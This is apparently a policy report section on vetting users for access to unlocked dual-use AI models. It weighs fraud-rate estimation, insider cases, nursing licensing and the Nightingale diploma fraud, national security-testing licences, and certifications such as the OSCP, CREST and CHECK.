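A provider can't calculate the percentage of an issuer's credential holders who are frauds from the number caught alone, because that number depends on both how much fraud there is and how much of it the issuer finds. Suppose an issuer with 100,000 holders has caught 30 people with false credentials. The fraud rate is 0.03% if the issuer catches every fraud, but 3% if it catches only one in a hundred, because there would then be 3,000 frauds.

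An issuer may report more fraud only because it has hired more investigators, and it may report none because it has no investigators. Ranking issuers by detected fraud would therefore penalize those that investigate most thoroughly.

Estimating the share of credentials that are false requires thoroughly checking everyone in a random sample of current holders, including those who have aroused no suspicion. Each fact should be confirmed with the body that originally recorded it, a process called primary-source verification. The sample also has to be large. If 0.2% of credentials were false, a sample of 1,000 would still have about a 13.5% chance of containing none. Finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%.

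An auditor can use covert test applications to measure how often an issuer catches a particular kind of false application. If the auditor submits 100 of them with the issuer's permission and the issuer catches 80, the detection rate for that kind is 80%. The test doesn't show how many real applicants submit false applications of that kind.

Both tests concern false credentials, so a malicious person with a genuine one would pass the audit. To estimate how common such people are, a provider could investigate a random sample of its approved accounts, though the investigation would miss any misuse that leaves no trace in the provider's records.

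### The BlackCat insiders

Three American security professionals had real jobs and skills, and used them against the kind of organisation they were supposed to protect. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, and Kevin Martin was a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint, according to CyberScoop. Angelo Martino was also a negotiator at DigitalMint. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and negotiators bargain with the attackers on the victim's behalf.

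In 2023 the three men attacked several American organisations with ransomware called BlackCat. According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026), BlackCat's developers supplied the software and the extortion platform in return for 20% of any ransom, while affiliates like these men found and attacked the victims. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, and another attack led to a leak of patient data from a doctor's office. Competence becomes dangerous when someone else supplies a powerful tool, as BlackCat's developers did here.

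Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to an extortion conspiracy, and a federal judge sentenced each to four years in prison at the end of April 2026. Martino received 70 months that July. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, BlackCat's operators also paid Martino for the confidential negotiating positions of five of his employer's clients. By the time he was sentenced, investigators had seized $10 million of his assets and the court had set a restitution hearing for 17 September. Prosecutors did not accuse either employer of involvement, as Information Age noted in *Cybersecurity professionals jailed for ransom attacks*.

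Checks on identity and competence would have counted in these men's favour. Their work would also have fitted Anthropic's programme, which now offers its lowest tier for activities including incident response. The Justice Department's announcements mention no earlier offences that a records check might have found.

Checking for authorisation is more promising. The owners of the attacked systems had not consented, so a provider that asked for proof of consent before each job would at least have forced the attackers to invent a client. But this check would not have hindered Martino's other crime, selling negotiating positions, because he was entitled to know them.

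The conspiracy began in April 2023, and the first guilty pleas came 32 months later. An issuer that revoked credentials only after a conviction would have vouched for all three men throughout the attacks.

The three convictions show that a provider cannot assume that no one with good credentials is malicious, though they do not establish the rate of misuse among incident responders.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

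Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he had worked since 1980. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Ivins had carried out the attack alone, using spores grown from a flask in his custody.

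No criminal court tested that conclusion, because Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. Their case rested on his access to the flask, unexplained late nights in the laboratory, his behaviour during the investigation and his rare skill with spores.

Later reviews weakened the scientific part of the case. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the anthrax having come from Ivins's flask but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere. It also found no scientific basis for inferring how much skill the attacker needed. *Anthrax* (2014), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, criticised the FBI for not including measures of uncertainty. According to Scientific American's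 *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*, one of the four genetic tests missed its marker in 43% of the samples that contained it. Neither review took a position on whether Ivins was guilty.

ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*, part of a joint investigation with Frontline and McClatchy, also disputed parts of the case but left much of it unchallenged. *New Documents Cast Doubt on Federal Anthrax Case* (Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) reported that Justice Department lawyers had questioned a key part of the case in a July 2011 court filing. The lawyers soon retracted those statements. The FBI stood by its finding and said it had never relied on the science alone, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*. The case is best described as substantial but circumstantial, and no jury heard it.

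The vetting failed whether or not Ivins mailed the letters. A court-ordered panel found that he had a long psychiatric history that would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if the screeners had known about it (CBS News, *Panel*). Ivins left the history off his annual medical forms, but he did name a psychiatrist he had seen, and investigators never interviewed her or read her records. Colleagues who saw his condition deteriorate in his final months did not report it. *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011) notes that the panel recommended changes to the screening of people who handle dangerous agents.

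A provider should be careful about drawing lessons from the panel's findings, because the panel was looking back at one man whom the FBI had already blamed. Refusing everyone with a psychiatric history would wrongly exclude the many who never hurt anyone. The more useful finding is that the screeners relied on what Ivins disclosed and did not follow up the leads he gave them.

The Army was also slow to withdraw Ivins's access. In November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house, it ended his access to the strain used in the letters, and in March 2008 it ended his access to all laboratories. If the FBI was right that he sent the letters, the attacker kept his access for six years after the attacks.

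Acting on suspicion alone would have been faster, but it would have caught the wrong people. In 2002 the FBI's interest in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory and had access to the same strain, became widely known. The Justice Department later conclusively ruled him out. Investigators looked into 1,040 people and, according to the department, only one of them had mailed the letters.

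## Professional licensing boards

A licensing board, usually part of a state's government, decides who may legally practise an occupation. Boards have more power than private certifiers over the people they approve. A nurse who loses a licence has to stop nursing, while a penetration tester who loses a certificate can usually keep working. American nursing is a good example because its boards share an examination and a national database, and because a large diploma fraud has shown which of their checks are reliable.

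### How a nurse gains a licence and loses it

An applicant for a licence must first graduate from a nursing programme that a state board has approved. In Florida, at least half of the curriculum must be hands-on clinical training, and applicants must supply official transcripts or equivalent documents before they can sit the national examination, the NCLEX, according to *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II* (2025), an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida. Passing the NCLEX makes the applicant eligible for a licence. Under a compact that 43 states have adopted, a nurse with a multistate licence can also work in the other member states without applying again.

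A licence does not always mean that someone has checked the holder's criminal record. An April 2025 audit by Maryland's Office of Legislative Audits, *Maryland Department of Health Regulatory Services*, found that ten of the state's health boards did not require criminal checks for applicants, did not receive alerts about later crimes, or both. State law requires these checks for only some health professions. As a result, several people held active licences despite convictions for which a board could have denied or revoked them.

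An employer can check a nurse's licence and disciplinary record in Nursys. *Reporting & Enforcement*, from the boards' association, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), describes Nursys as the only national database of these records. NCSBN says the data come directly from the boards, so a lookup amounts to primary-source verification. Each nurse has a unique number, and employers can sign up for automatic notices of discipline. Nursys covers only the boards that take part. Federal law also requires reports of disciplinary action to a separate database, the National Practitioner Data Bank.

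Removing a nurse from practice takes longer. Patients, employers, colleagues or members of the public can complain. The board first decides whether it has the power to act on the complaint, then gathers evidence and gives the nurse a chance to respond. If it finds a violation, it chooses a penalty and reports it to the databases. According to NCSBN's *Discipline*, boards discipline fewer than 1% of nursing licences a year. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* puts the figure for physicians at about 0.5% and notes that states differ widely in how often they suspend or revoke licences. Both figures leave out misconduct that nobody reports or that a board can't prove.

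All 59 nursing boards in NCSBN's *2025 Discipline Survey* (2026) can revoke a licence, and 50 can order a summary suspension, which takes effect before a full hearing. Thirty-seven need only show that a violation is more likely than not, while 17 must meet a stricter standard. Five boards, including New York's, have no rule requiring anyone to report violations.

Martin (2021), NCSBN's research director, followed complaints at ten boards between June 2018 and June 2020 and found that the median complaint took about 177 days to resolve. The typical investigator had 60 cases, and complaints tended to run late once an investigator had more than 38. The sample was small, with most boards contributing about five cases, and the true median is probably longer because more than a quarter of the cases were still open when the study ended.

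Some boards are much slower. In February 2024, Maryland's nursing board had 3,307 open complaints, and 2,411 of them were more than two years old, although the board was supposed to finish investigating within nine months. Nobody had investigated a complaint received in December 2021 that alleged sexual abuse by a nurse. These numbers overstate how long a typical complaint takes, because slow cases stay open longer and so make up a larger share of open complaints. But Arizona's auditors randomly sampled 25 closed complaints and found that 12 had missed the state's 180-day limit, according to YourValley's *New report nursing board handling complaints too slowly*. Four of the late cases were serious enough that the nurse surrendered the licence.

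Nurses under investigation keep working with valid licences unless the board suspends them. A provider that checked a nurse's licence every day would see nothing wrong for months, and the misconduct may have begun long before anyone complained.

### Operation Nightingale

In January 2023, federal prosecutors in Florida charged 25 people over the sale of nursing diplomas and transcripts to buyers who had not completed the training. Three schools had issued more than 7,600 of the false diplomas, according to the prosecutors' statement, *Fraudulent Nursing Diploma Scheme Leads to Federal Charges Against 25 Defendants*. The state had authorised the schools to train nurses. The investigation, Operation Nightingale, began in 2019 with a tip from Maryland.

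In a second phase, in September 2025, prosecutors charged 12 people linked to other Florida schools and about 7,300 more false diplomas. One of them, the school owner Carleen Noreus, pleaded guilty in June 2026 after a two-week trial. The prosecutors' announcement, *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty*, attributes 2,956 false diplomas to Noreus and gives the number of buyers who passed the examination.

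| | False diplomas | Buyers who passed the examination | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | More than 7,600 | About 2,400 or 2,800 (32% or 37%) | 30, all convicted |
| Phase II | About 7,300 | Not announced for the whole phase; about 2,274 of 2,956 (77%) at Noreus's schools | 13 charged by June 2026 |

Both figures for phase I come from federal officials. The lower one is in Fortune's *Over 7,600 fraudulent nursing degrees are circulating in the American healthcare system* (2023), an Associated Press story, and the higher one is in Becker's Hospital Review's *37% of nurses in degree scheme passed NCLEX, feds say*. None of these counts shows what share of American nurses have false diplomas, or even how many buyers went on to get a licence.

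Officials said in 2023 that they had not found any patients harmed by these nurses. A prosecutor has since alleged in a court filing that a nurse with a diploma from one of Noreus's schools contributed to the death of a hospital patient in St Louis in 2023 by failing to report an irregular heartbeat in time (Miami Herald's *Nursing school operator pleads guilty to selling fake diplomas in South Florida*). The judge limited what prosecutors could ask the nurse at the trial, and the trial ended in a guilty plea, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true.

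State boards responded differently to the same evidence. By March 2023, New Jersey had ordered 46 nurses to stop practising, while Texas had filed charges against 23 but let them keep working in the meantime, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *States take action against nurses tied to degree scheme*. Mathias (2023) reported that New York asked 903 nurses to prove their credentials or give up their licences. In Connecticut, nearly 100 nurses surrendered or lost their licences between late 2022 and February 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *Another Fake Nursing License Revoked As 'Operation Nightingale' Continues*. The Georgia Board of Nursing's *Minutes Board Meeting February 12 2026* shows that the board was still closing Nightingale cases that month.

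Maryland's board used emergency suspensions. Its list of orders, *Operation Nightingale and the Fraudulent Nursing School Investigation*, includes some from late 2021 and early 2022, when the board was already helping the FBI, and a large group from early March 2023, about six weeks after the public announcement. Several nurses in that group permanently surrendered their licences on 28 June. The board suspended another nurse in May 2022 and revoked the licence the following March. An AI provider that acted only on final orders would have left these nurses with access for three to nine months after their suspensions.

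The board handled other referrals less well. Federal investigators had referred 287 people with Maryland licences. State auditors found that 259 of them still had active licences in February 2024, and that the board could not document having investigated any of them. At least 131 of the 259 were working in Maryland medical facilities as of December 2023.

The board later located most of the records and reported finding no cause to discipline 205 of the 259. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Board of Nursing has cleared hundreds of cases of questionable documentation* (2025) gives the other results: three nurses lost the privilege to practise in Maryland, seven faced charges, three surrendered their licences, 12 applicants withdrew, and the board closed three cases without action. It was still missing records for 26. If the 205 decisions are right, a provider that had banned everyone on the federal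 list would have wrongly refused most of them. However, the auditors' criticism is a reason to be cautious about relying on those decisions.

### Why the diploma check failed and the examination partly worked

The check on education failed because the schools themselves sold the false documents. The usual way to catch a forged certificate is to ask the issuer (primary-source verification), but that would not have helped here because a school could have confirmed a diploma it had sold. A board has to find out whether the school really teaches its students, which is harder than confirming that a document is genuine.

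The examination worked better. Roughly two thirds of the phase I buyers did not pass it, though some may never have taken it. The Florida board also shut one school in 2017 because too few of its graduates were passing, according to *Former nursing school president sentenced to 21 months* in Becker's ASC Review. But closing a school does not identify which of its past graduates never attended.

The examination stopped fewer than a quarter of the buyers at Noreus's schools. The Miami Herald attributes the passes to coaching and earlier nursing experience, since many buyers across the wider scheme were already licensed practical nurses who wanted the higher qualification. They may well have known the material, but the examination could not establish that they had completed the required hours of supervised patient care, which the diploma was supposed to prove.

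Two checks therefore protect a provider less than they seem to if one of them can be bought. A provider should ask the issuer of a credential which facts the issuer tests itself and which it takes from somebody else. Neither check tested intent, and someone who bought a diploma and then passed the exam honestly had shown both competence and dishonesty.

### Whom licensing keeps out

Even an honest and careful board excludes people, because the training it requires takes time and money. Economists have tried to measure whether the public benefits enough to justify that exclusion.

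*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) studies occupations that some states license more heavily than others. It estimates how licensing changes wages, hours and employment, then uses a model of the labour market to work out who gains and who loses. Licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. On average, it reduced an occupation's surplus, the net benefit to workers and consumers, by 12%.

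Workers bore 70% of that loss and consumers 30%. Licensing raised prices, but consumers also valued the services more, which offset 80% of the increase. For example, if a visit costs $10 more, the customer gets about $8 of additional value and is about $2 worse off. Higher wages covered only 60% of workers' costs for the required training.

On these estimates, many licensed workers lose from licensing too, which is evidence against the view that they profit at everyone else's expense. Customers were also apparently getting better service, which is some support for licensing. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* reports that the effects look more favourable in occupations where licensing is more common. The 12% loss is therefore a poor guide to professions such as medicine, which every state licenses.

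Defenders of licensing can also cite direct evidence on health. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees, 2020) studied American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times in the early twentieth century, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. This was a large benefit at a time when many midwives had little formal training. Whether a licence does as much good today depends on how badly unlicensed practitioners would perform and whether customers could tell.

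All of this evidence concerns the quality of ordinary work. It doesn't show that licensing prevents deliberate misuse, which is the provider's main worry. The welfare loss also wouldn't apply directly to a rule about access to a model, but such a rule would make the licence more valuable, and some people would pay for training they wouldn't otherwise need.

Licences are also hard to transfer between states. *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?* (Johnson and Kleiner, 2017) compared moves between states by people in 22 licensed occupations with those of other workers. Because people who dislike moving might choose licensed work, the study used information on long-distance moves to separate that tendency from the effect of the licence. Workers in occupations with state-specific examinations moved between states 36% less than others did. There was no such reduction in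 occupations with national examinations, and lawyers moved more once states agreed to recognise one another's licences. The published version (2020) still finds that licensing reduces migration, but by too little to explain much of the long decline in Americans' moves between states.

Immigrants face further obstacles, such as language requirements and boards that may not recognise foreign diplomas. Federman, Harrington and Krynski (2006) studied Vietnamese manicurists in the United States and found fewer of them in states that required more training hours or some proficiency in English. A provider with users worldwide would create similar barriers if it accepted licences from only a few countries. An examination that people can take anywhere would exclude fewer users.

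### When practitioners regulate their competitors

Licensing boards need members who understand the work. These are usually practitioners, who may gain by keeping others out of the profession. The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015).

Dentists in North Carolina had been whitening teeth since the 1990s. Around 2003 other businesses began offering it at lower prices, and dentists complained to the state's dental board. Few complaints mentioned harm to customers. Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the board's eight seats. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, and the businesses left the market. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board.

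The board argued that it was immune from federal competition law because it was a state agency. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only when the state actively supervises what the board does. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the board was immune because North Carolina had made it a state agency.

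The decision still allows practitioners to sit on boards, and the dentists may have sincerely believed that whitening was unsafe in other hands. A provider could face the same conflict of interest if it let a body run by established security firms decide who gets an unlocked model. Those firms know what good testing looks like, but they also compete with freelancers and start-ups, and could set a standard that new rivals struggle to meet. A purely private body would have no basis for claiming the immunity that the dental board sought.

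### Occupations that have no board

Most countries don't license security researchers or molecular biologists, so the people who most need dual-use capabilities usually have no licence to check. Some places, such as California, license laboratory staff who test patients' samples, but a virologist studying how a virus spreads between animals generally needs no personal licence to do research. A medical licence shows that the holder may treat patients and is a basis for registering to prescribe controlled drugs, but it is a poor substitute because most physicians have never worked with a dangerous pathogen.

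Security testers typically rely on voluntary certificates instead. Singapore, Ghana and Malaysia are exceptions, and each has drawn the boundary of its licence differently.

In April 2022, Singapore began licensing providers of penetration testing and managed security operations centre monitoring, in which a provider watches a client's systems for attacks. The requirement, under the Cybersecurity Act, covers businesses and self-employed people, including foreign ones, who sell these services in Singapore. Employees of licensed firms don't need their own licences, and neither do companies' internal teams. A 2017 draft of the law would have required licences for some individual practitioners, but the government dropped the idea after a public consultation.

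Applicants must be "fit and proper". The regulator considers factors such as convictions for fraud or dishonesty, and for a business it examines the senior managers responsible for the service. The process mostly checks past conduct and includes no national skills examination comparable to the NCLEX. When the scheme began, a two-year licence cost S$500 for an individual and S$1,000 for a business, which is unlikely to keep out a serious firm. Selling either service without a licence can bring a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Licensees must also keep records of their jobs for three years, which could help an investigator find out who had tested a system and when.

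Ghana's scheme is broader than Singapore's. It covers firms that sell services such as penetration testing and digital forensics, establishments such as forensic laboratories, and individual professionals. Ghana's Cyber Security Authority began issuing licences and accreditations in March 2023 under a 2020 law, and extended the compliance deadline from September to the end of that year. Ghana calls its approval of individuals "accreditation", a word that other schemes usually keep for organisations. The authority considers an individual's qualifications and experience, so its approval is closer than Singapore's to what a nursing board does. This accreditation could be useful to an AI provider because it would apply to the person who types the request.

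Malaysia's Cyber Security Act came into force in August 2024 and licenses the same two services as Singapore's. It also applies to whoever provides the service, and exempts a company that serves a related company. Applicants must meet requirements set by the regulator and have no conviction for fraud, dishonesty or moral turpitude. Licensees must keep records for six years. The maximum penalties for unlicensed work are RM500,000 and ten years in prison, far heavier than Singapore's.

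No published study appears to have evaluated whether any of these schemes has reduced misuse by security professionals. This would be difficult to study because the laws are recent and a tester's secret attacks would not appear in the licensee's records. A provider could reasonably accept a Singaporean or Malaysian licence as evidence about a testing firm, much as Anthropic accepts Britain's CHECK status. This would not help the administrator with the mail server, who doesn't need a licence in either country because they test only their employer's own machines.

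## Security certifications and accredited testing firms

The CISSP, OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester are among the best-known voluntary certificates in security. Anthropic accepts the last three as evidence of a red team's skill. Firms that employ testers can also seek accreditation, which gives an AI provider an organisation to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

### What the examinations test

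ISC2, a professional association, awards the CISSP for broad knowledge of how to manage security. Two other certificates are for penetration testers. The training company OffSec awards the OSCP, and GIAC, an affiliate of the SANS Institute, awards the GPEN.

| Certificate | Examination | Other requirements | Price | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISSP | Written | Five years' relevant work and an endorsement | $749 | Three years |
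| OSCP+ | Practical, nearly 24 hours, plus a report | None | $1,699 without the course | Three years; the older OSCP does not expire |
| GPEN | Questions and some practical tasks | None | About $8,700 or more with the SANS course, much less without it | Four years |
| CREST Registered Tester | Practical, two and a half hours | A pass in CREST's entry-level examination | £600, plus £275 for the entry-level examination | Three years |

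The OSCP+ price comes from OffSec's *OSCP+ Standalone Exam* and the CREST fees from CREST's *Certifications pricing & booking*. The other two figures have less reliable sources. The CISSP fee comes from a consumer price guide, *How much does OSCP certification cost?*, and the GPEN estimate from *OSCP Cert Review* on appl3tree's personal blog.

OSCP+ candidates attack six machines on a simulated network. Under OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, edited April 2026), they have 23 hours and 45 minutes for the attacks and another 24 hours to submit a report. They need 70 of 100 points to pass, and they lose points if the report lacks the detail a competent reader would need to repeat each attack. The CREST examination is shorter and more basic. Candidates use common tools to look for known flaws, exploit some of them, and must score at least 60% on both networks and web applications.

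Both examinations resemble what the administrator with the mail server wants to do, whereas a CISSP holder may never have written an exploit. But of the four issuers, only ISC2 requires work experience and someone to endorse the candidate's account of it. The three certificates that Anthropic accepts involve neither a reference nor a criminal records check, so they are evidence of competence but not of past conduct.

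The certifications also differ in how well the issuer knows who took the exam. According to CREST's *CRT FAQs*, candidates must bring two government-issued identity documents to a test centre and hand over their phones. OSCP+ candidates work on their own computers while a proctor watches remotely, and GIAC candidates can choose either a test centre or remote supervision.

However, some people hold the CREST Registered Tester certificate without having sat its practical examination, because CREST recognises the OSCP as equivalent. In *I passed the CREST CPSA*, robscharf describes getting the certificate this way after passing only CREST's entry-level test. A provider that counted an OSCP and a CREST certificate as two proofs of skill might be counting one examination twice.

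An OSCP can also be very old. OffSec says the only difference between it and the newer OSCP+ is that the OSCP+ expires after three years unless the holder renews it, for example by passing another exam. A provider that accepts the plain OSCP without asking when it was earned may be relying on skills the holder last demonstrated a decade ago.

### Rules of conduct and revocation

All four issuers have rules of conduct. OffSec's *Academic Policy*, updated in June 2026, forbids certificate holders from using what they have learned to break the law or harm anyone. OffSec says it will revoke all of a violator's certificates and ban them for life. Holders must promptly report anything that might affect their certification, including legal restrictions and violations of professional conduct. OffSec may disclose a person's status to anyone who asks.

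CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2026), reissued the same month, has more detailed rules about the work itself. A tester on a CREST assignment must have a proper contract and stay within its scope. CREST can revoke all of a tester's certificates immediately, bar them from its examinations, remove them from its register and inform third parties.

This would be useful to a provider, but the code covers only "CREST assignments", meaning jobs done by a CREST member firm. The code nominally applies to independent testers too, but on a plain reading its rule about scope would not cover a freelancer's own contracts, let alone an attack carried out in someone's spare time. CREST might still be able to punish such a person for bringing it into disrepute.

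Neither OffSec's policy nor CREST's code gives the number of certificates revoked. OffSec also declines to publish how many people hold its certificates or what share of candidates pass, so even if it published the number of revocations, the revocation rate would be hard to estimate.

### What accrediting the firm adds

A testing firm is easier to hold accountable than an individual certified tester, who can close an account and disappear after misbehaving. The firm has contracts, clients and usually insurance, so a provider can demand an explanation from it and a victim can sue it.

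To earn accreditation from CREST, a firm must pass an audit of its quality processes, data handling and testing methods. CREST does not guarantee the results of the firm's work. Firms that aren't ready can take up to four years to reach full accreditation through a staged pathway, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*. A provider should therefore check which stage a firm has reached. The Bank of England already builds on this accreditation in its scheme for testing financial institutions. Its guide to the scheme, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, includes CREST's accreditation process.

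CREST's *Complaints Process* (2021) set a target of eight weeks for dealing with most complaints about member firms. That is much faster than nursing boards typically manage, but it is not a measured result. Only clients, potential clients and CREST itself could use the process, so an AI provider that saw an accredited firm misusing a model would have had to persuade CREST to open a case. CREST was also unlikely to reach a final decision while legal proceedings were pending, so in a case like that of the BlackCat insiders it would probably have waited for the courts. In the meantime, the provider would have had to suspend the firm's access on its own judgement.

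Britain's CHECK scheme is stricter about individuals. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, uses it to approve firms that test public-sector and other critical systems. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to have SC clearance, a form of government vetting, and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. A named permanent employee must lead each test and is responsible for the team's behaviour. The NCSC also looks into convictions of the firm and its officers, so CHECK approval is much better evidence of past conduct than a certificate alone.

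CHECK used to rely on examinations, including CREST's, but team leaders have needed a professional title since 2025, and other testers had until March 2026 to get one, according to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025). CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* gives the new rule, but its FAQ for candidates still describes the Registered Tester examination as the minimum standard for CHECK team members. A provider should check a scheme's requirements with the body that runs it.

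CHECK also does more than the other schemes to establish authorisation. Before a test, the firm must meet the people who own the risk and technical staff who know where the organisation's systems end. Its report must list which machines were in and out of scope, and its contract must allow it to give the NCSC a copy. If the administrator's company hired a CHECK firm, there would be a record that the owner had agreed to an attack on the mail server. The report comes after the test, so a provider that wanted to prevent an unauthorised attack would have to ask for the agreed scope beforehand.

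FedRAMP 3PAO (third-party assessment organisation) status is for firms that assess cloud services. An accreditation body first examines the firm's competence and impartiality against an international standard for inspection bodies. Penetration testing is only one part of the job, so this status is better evidence of a firm's independence than of its skill at attacking a bank or a power station.

### The leaked examination notes at NCC Group

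In August 2020, files with the name of NCC Group, a British testing firm and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some contained material about two of CREST's advanced examinations. The case shows fairly well what a certifier can do about a member firm. NCC Group is now one of OpenAI's partners.

CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigator reviewed about 400 files, found 25 of concern and interviewed 22 people in confidence. A year later, CREST concluded that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code and confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the examinations, and someone else had written notes based on them.

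CREST found no sign that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. NCC Group (2021) also stressed that there was no evidence the company had known about or condoned the activity. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reported that nobody ever established who had posted the files.

CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer and imposed new security and process requirements, but decided the case did not meet the threshold for expulsion. It also updated the examinations, promised members clearer guidance on training, and planned to make them declare the training material they use. In 2024 it amended its code to make clear that candidates who use unauthorised material may face sanctions.

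By the time CREST reached its conclusions, the breaches were at least six years old. Accrediting firms has an advantage here, because the employer was still there to accept the new requirements even if some of the individuals had left. The case is less reassuring about detection, because CREST learned of the breaches only after somebody put the files online. The lack of anomalies among NCC Group's candidates also doesn't rule out that a few of them gained a small advantage.

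Critics questioned how far CREST could judge its own members. The chair of its British branch was a director at NCC Group, though he recused himself, and member firms had elected the panel that made the recommendations. Ian Glover, then CREST's president, replied that every member pays the same fee, so CREST had no reason to favour a large one. But CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), so outsiders could not judge whether the penalty fitted the findings.

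A harsher response can hurt people who did nothing wrong. After a scandal over cheating in English-language tests, Britain's Home Office excluded individuals and shut down colleges. In the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests*, the head of the office criticised the Home Office for not working as hard to protect people who had not cheated as it did to act against cheating. A provider that cut off every tester at a firm because of two employees could make the same mistake.

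### What an examination shows when a model can do the work

OffSec bans AI chatbots from all its examinations except the OSEE, which is for experts in writing exploits. It compares using a chatbot to getting help from another person, and says that candidates would rely on it instead of applying their own methods. CREST's examination machine has no internet connection. LakeCTF, a hacking contest at the Swiss university EPFL, also banned AI. *The no-LLM policy* says that models had become too good at the challenges, and that contestants did best by improving their AI agents instead of learning the subject.

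A certificate from an exam that bans AI models still shows that the holder could do the work without one, provided the exam was well supervised. Such a ban is easier to enforce in CREST's test centres than in the OSCP+ exam, where candidates use their own computers and may consult most of the internet.

Unaided skill still matters to a provider. A tester who understands an exploit can see that the model's version might crash the client's mail server. Earning the certificate also takes time. OffSec says its OSCP course has 304 hours of content, and people who have put that much time into a career have more to lose by misusing a model.

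But none of these exams measures how well a candidate supervises a model that carries out the attack, though users with unlocked access will increasingly work this way. An examiner could test this by giving candidates a capable model and a network in which some machines are off limits, then failing anyone who lets the model reach those machines. OffSec's decision to allow AI in the OSEE may be a step in this direction, although OffSec gives no reason for the exception in its policy and doesn't mention marking candidates on how they control the model.

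### CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled testing

CREST has begun to assess how firms use AI, but not how individual testers use it. On 28 July 2026 it opened applications for an accreditation based on a new section on responsible AI use in its general requirements for firms and a new annex on AI in its penetration testing standard (Simpson, 2026, writing for CREST). More than 50 members had already started the process. In CREST's research, 69% of penetration testing providers used AI. Much of that use may be fairly routine, since Computer Weekly reported CREST figures of 47% for using AI to report vulnerabilities and 44% for using it in scanning.

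The first ten firms to gain CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing were Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

CREST says the annex provides assurance that firms use AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". *What CREST's New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*, by Packetlabs executive Kucinic, lists governance, oversight, transparency and professional judgement among the areas the annex covers. CREST can enforce the annex through its existing complaints and discipline processes, which its chief executive said cover the accreditation (Infosecurity Magazine, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

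This accreditation is probably the nearest thing to a professional standard for using powerful models in security testing. But CREST designed it mainly to reassure clients, who want to know that a firm's AI won't leak their data or invent findings. A provider also needs to know that the firm's staff won't misuse the model. CREST's public descriptions of the accreditation do not mention which employees may use an unlocked model, whether the firm checks their backgrounds, how it protects its account, or how quickly CREST would warn a provider about a violation.

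Clients' wishes can even conflict with the provider's. Packetlabs says it keeps its clients' data out of public AI services, while Anthropic retains most participants' data to look for misuse. If the unlocked model counts as a public service, a firm that has made such a promise might need its clients' consent before using the model on their systems.

CREST has since opened another accreditation, for firms that test the security of clients' AI systems (Compare the Cloud, *Testing the testers*). This accreditation should show that a firm understands how models fail, but it isn't designed to show that the firm can safely use a model to attack other systems.

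A provider could reasonably treat CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled testing as strong supporting evidence and ask CREST to add the missing checks. Requiring the accreditation now would exclude most testing firms, and even NCC Group was not among the first ten firms accredited.

### Who can't get these credentials

The two examinations required to become a CREST Registered Tester cost £875 before tax. A consultancy can treat this as an ordinary business expense, but it could be months of income for a freelancer in a poorer country. Working for a CREST member firm can also lower the price. When CREST launched the current examination in 2023, it temporarily gave employees of member firms a 75% discount and everyone else a 40% discount (Meaker, 2023, *New CREST Registered Penetration Tester (CRT) exam offered globally*).

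Freelancers are at a greater disadvantage under CHECK because they cannot lead a test without becoming a permanent employee. CHECK also requires SC clearance, which normally depends on several years' residence in Britain and so rules out most of the world's testers.

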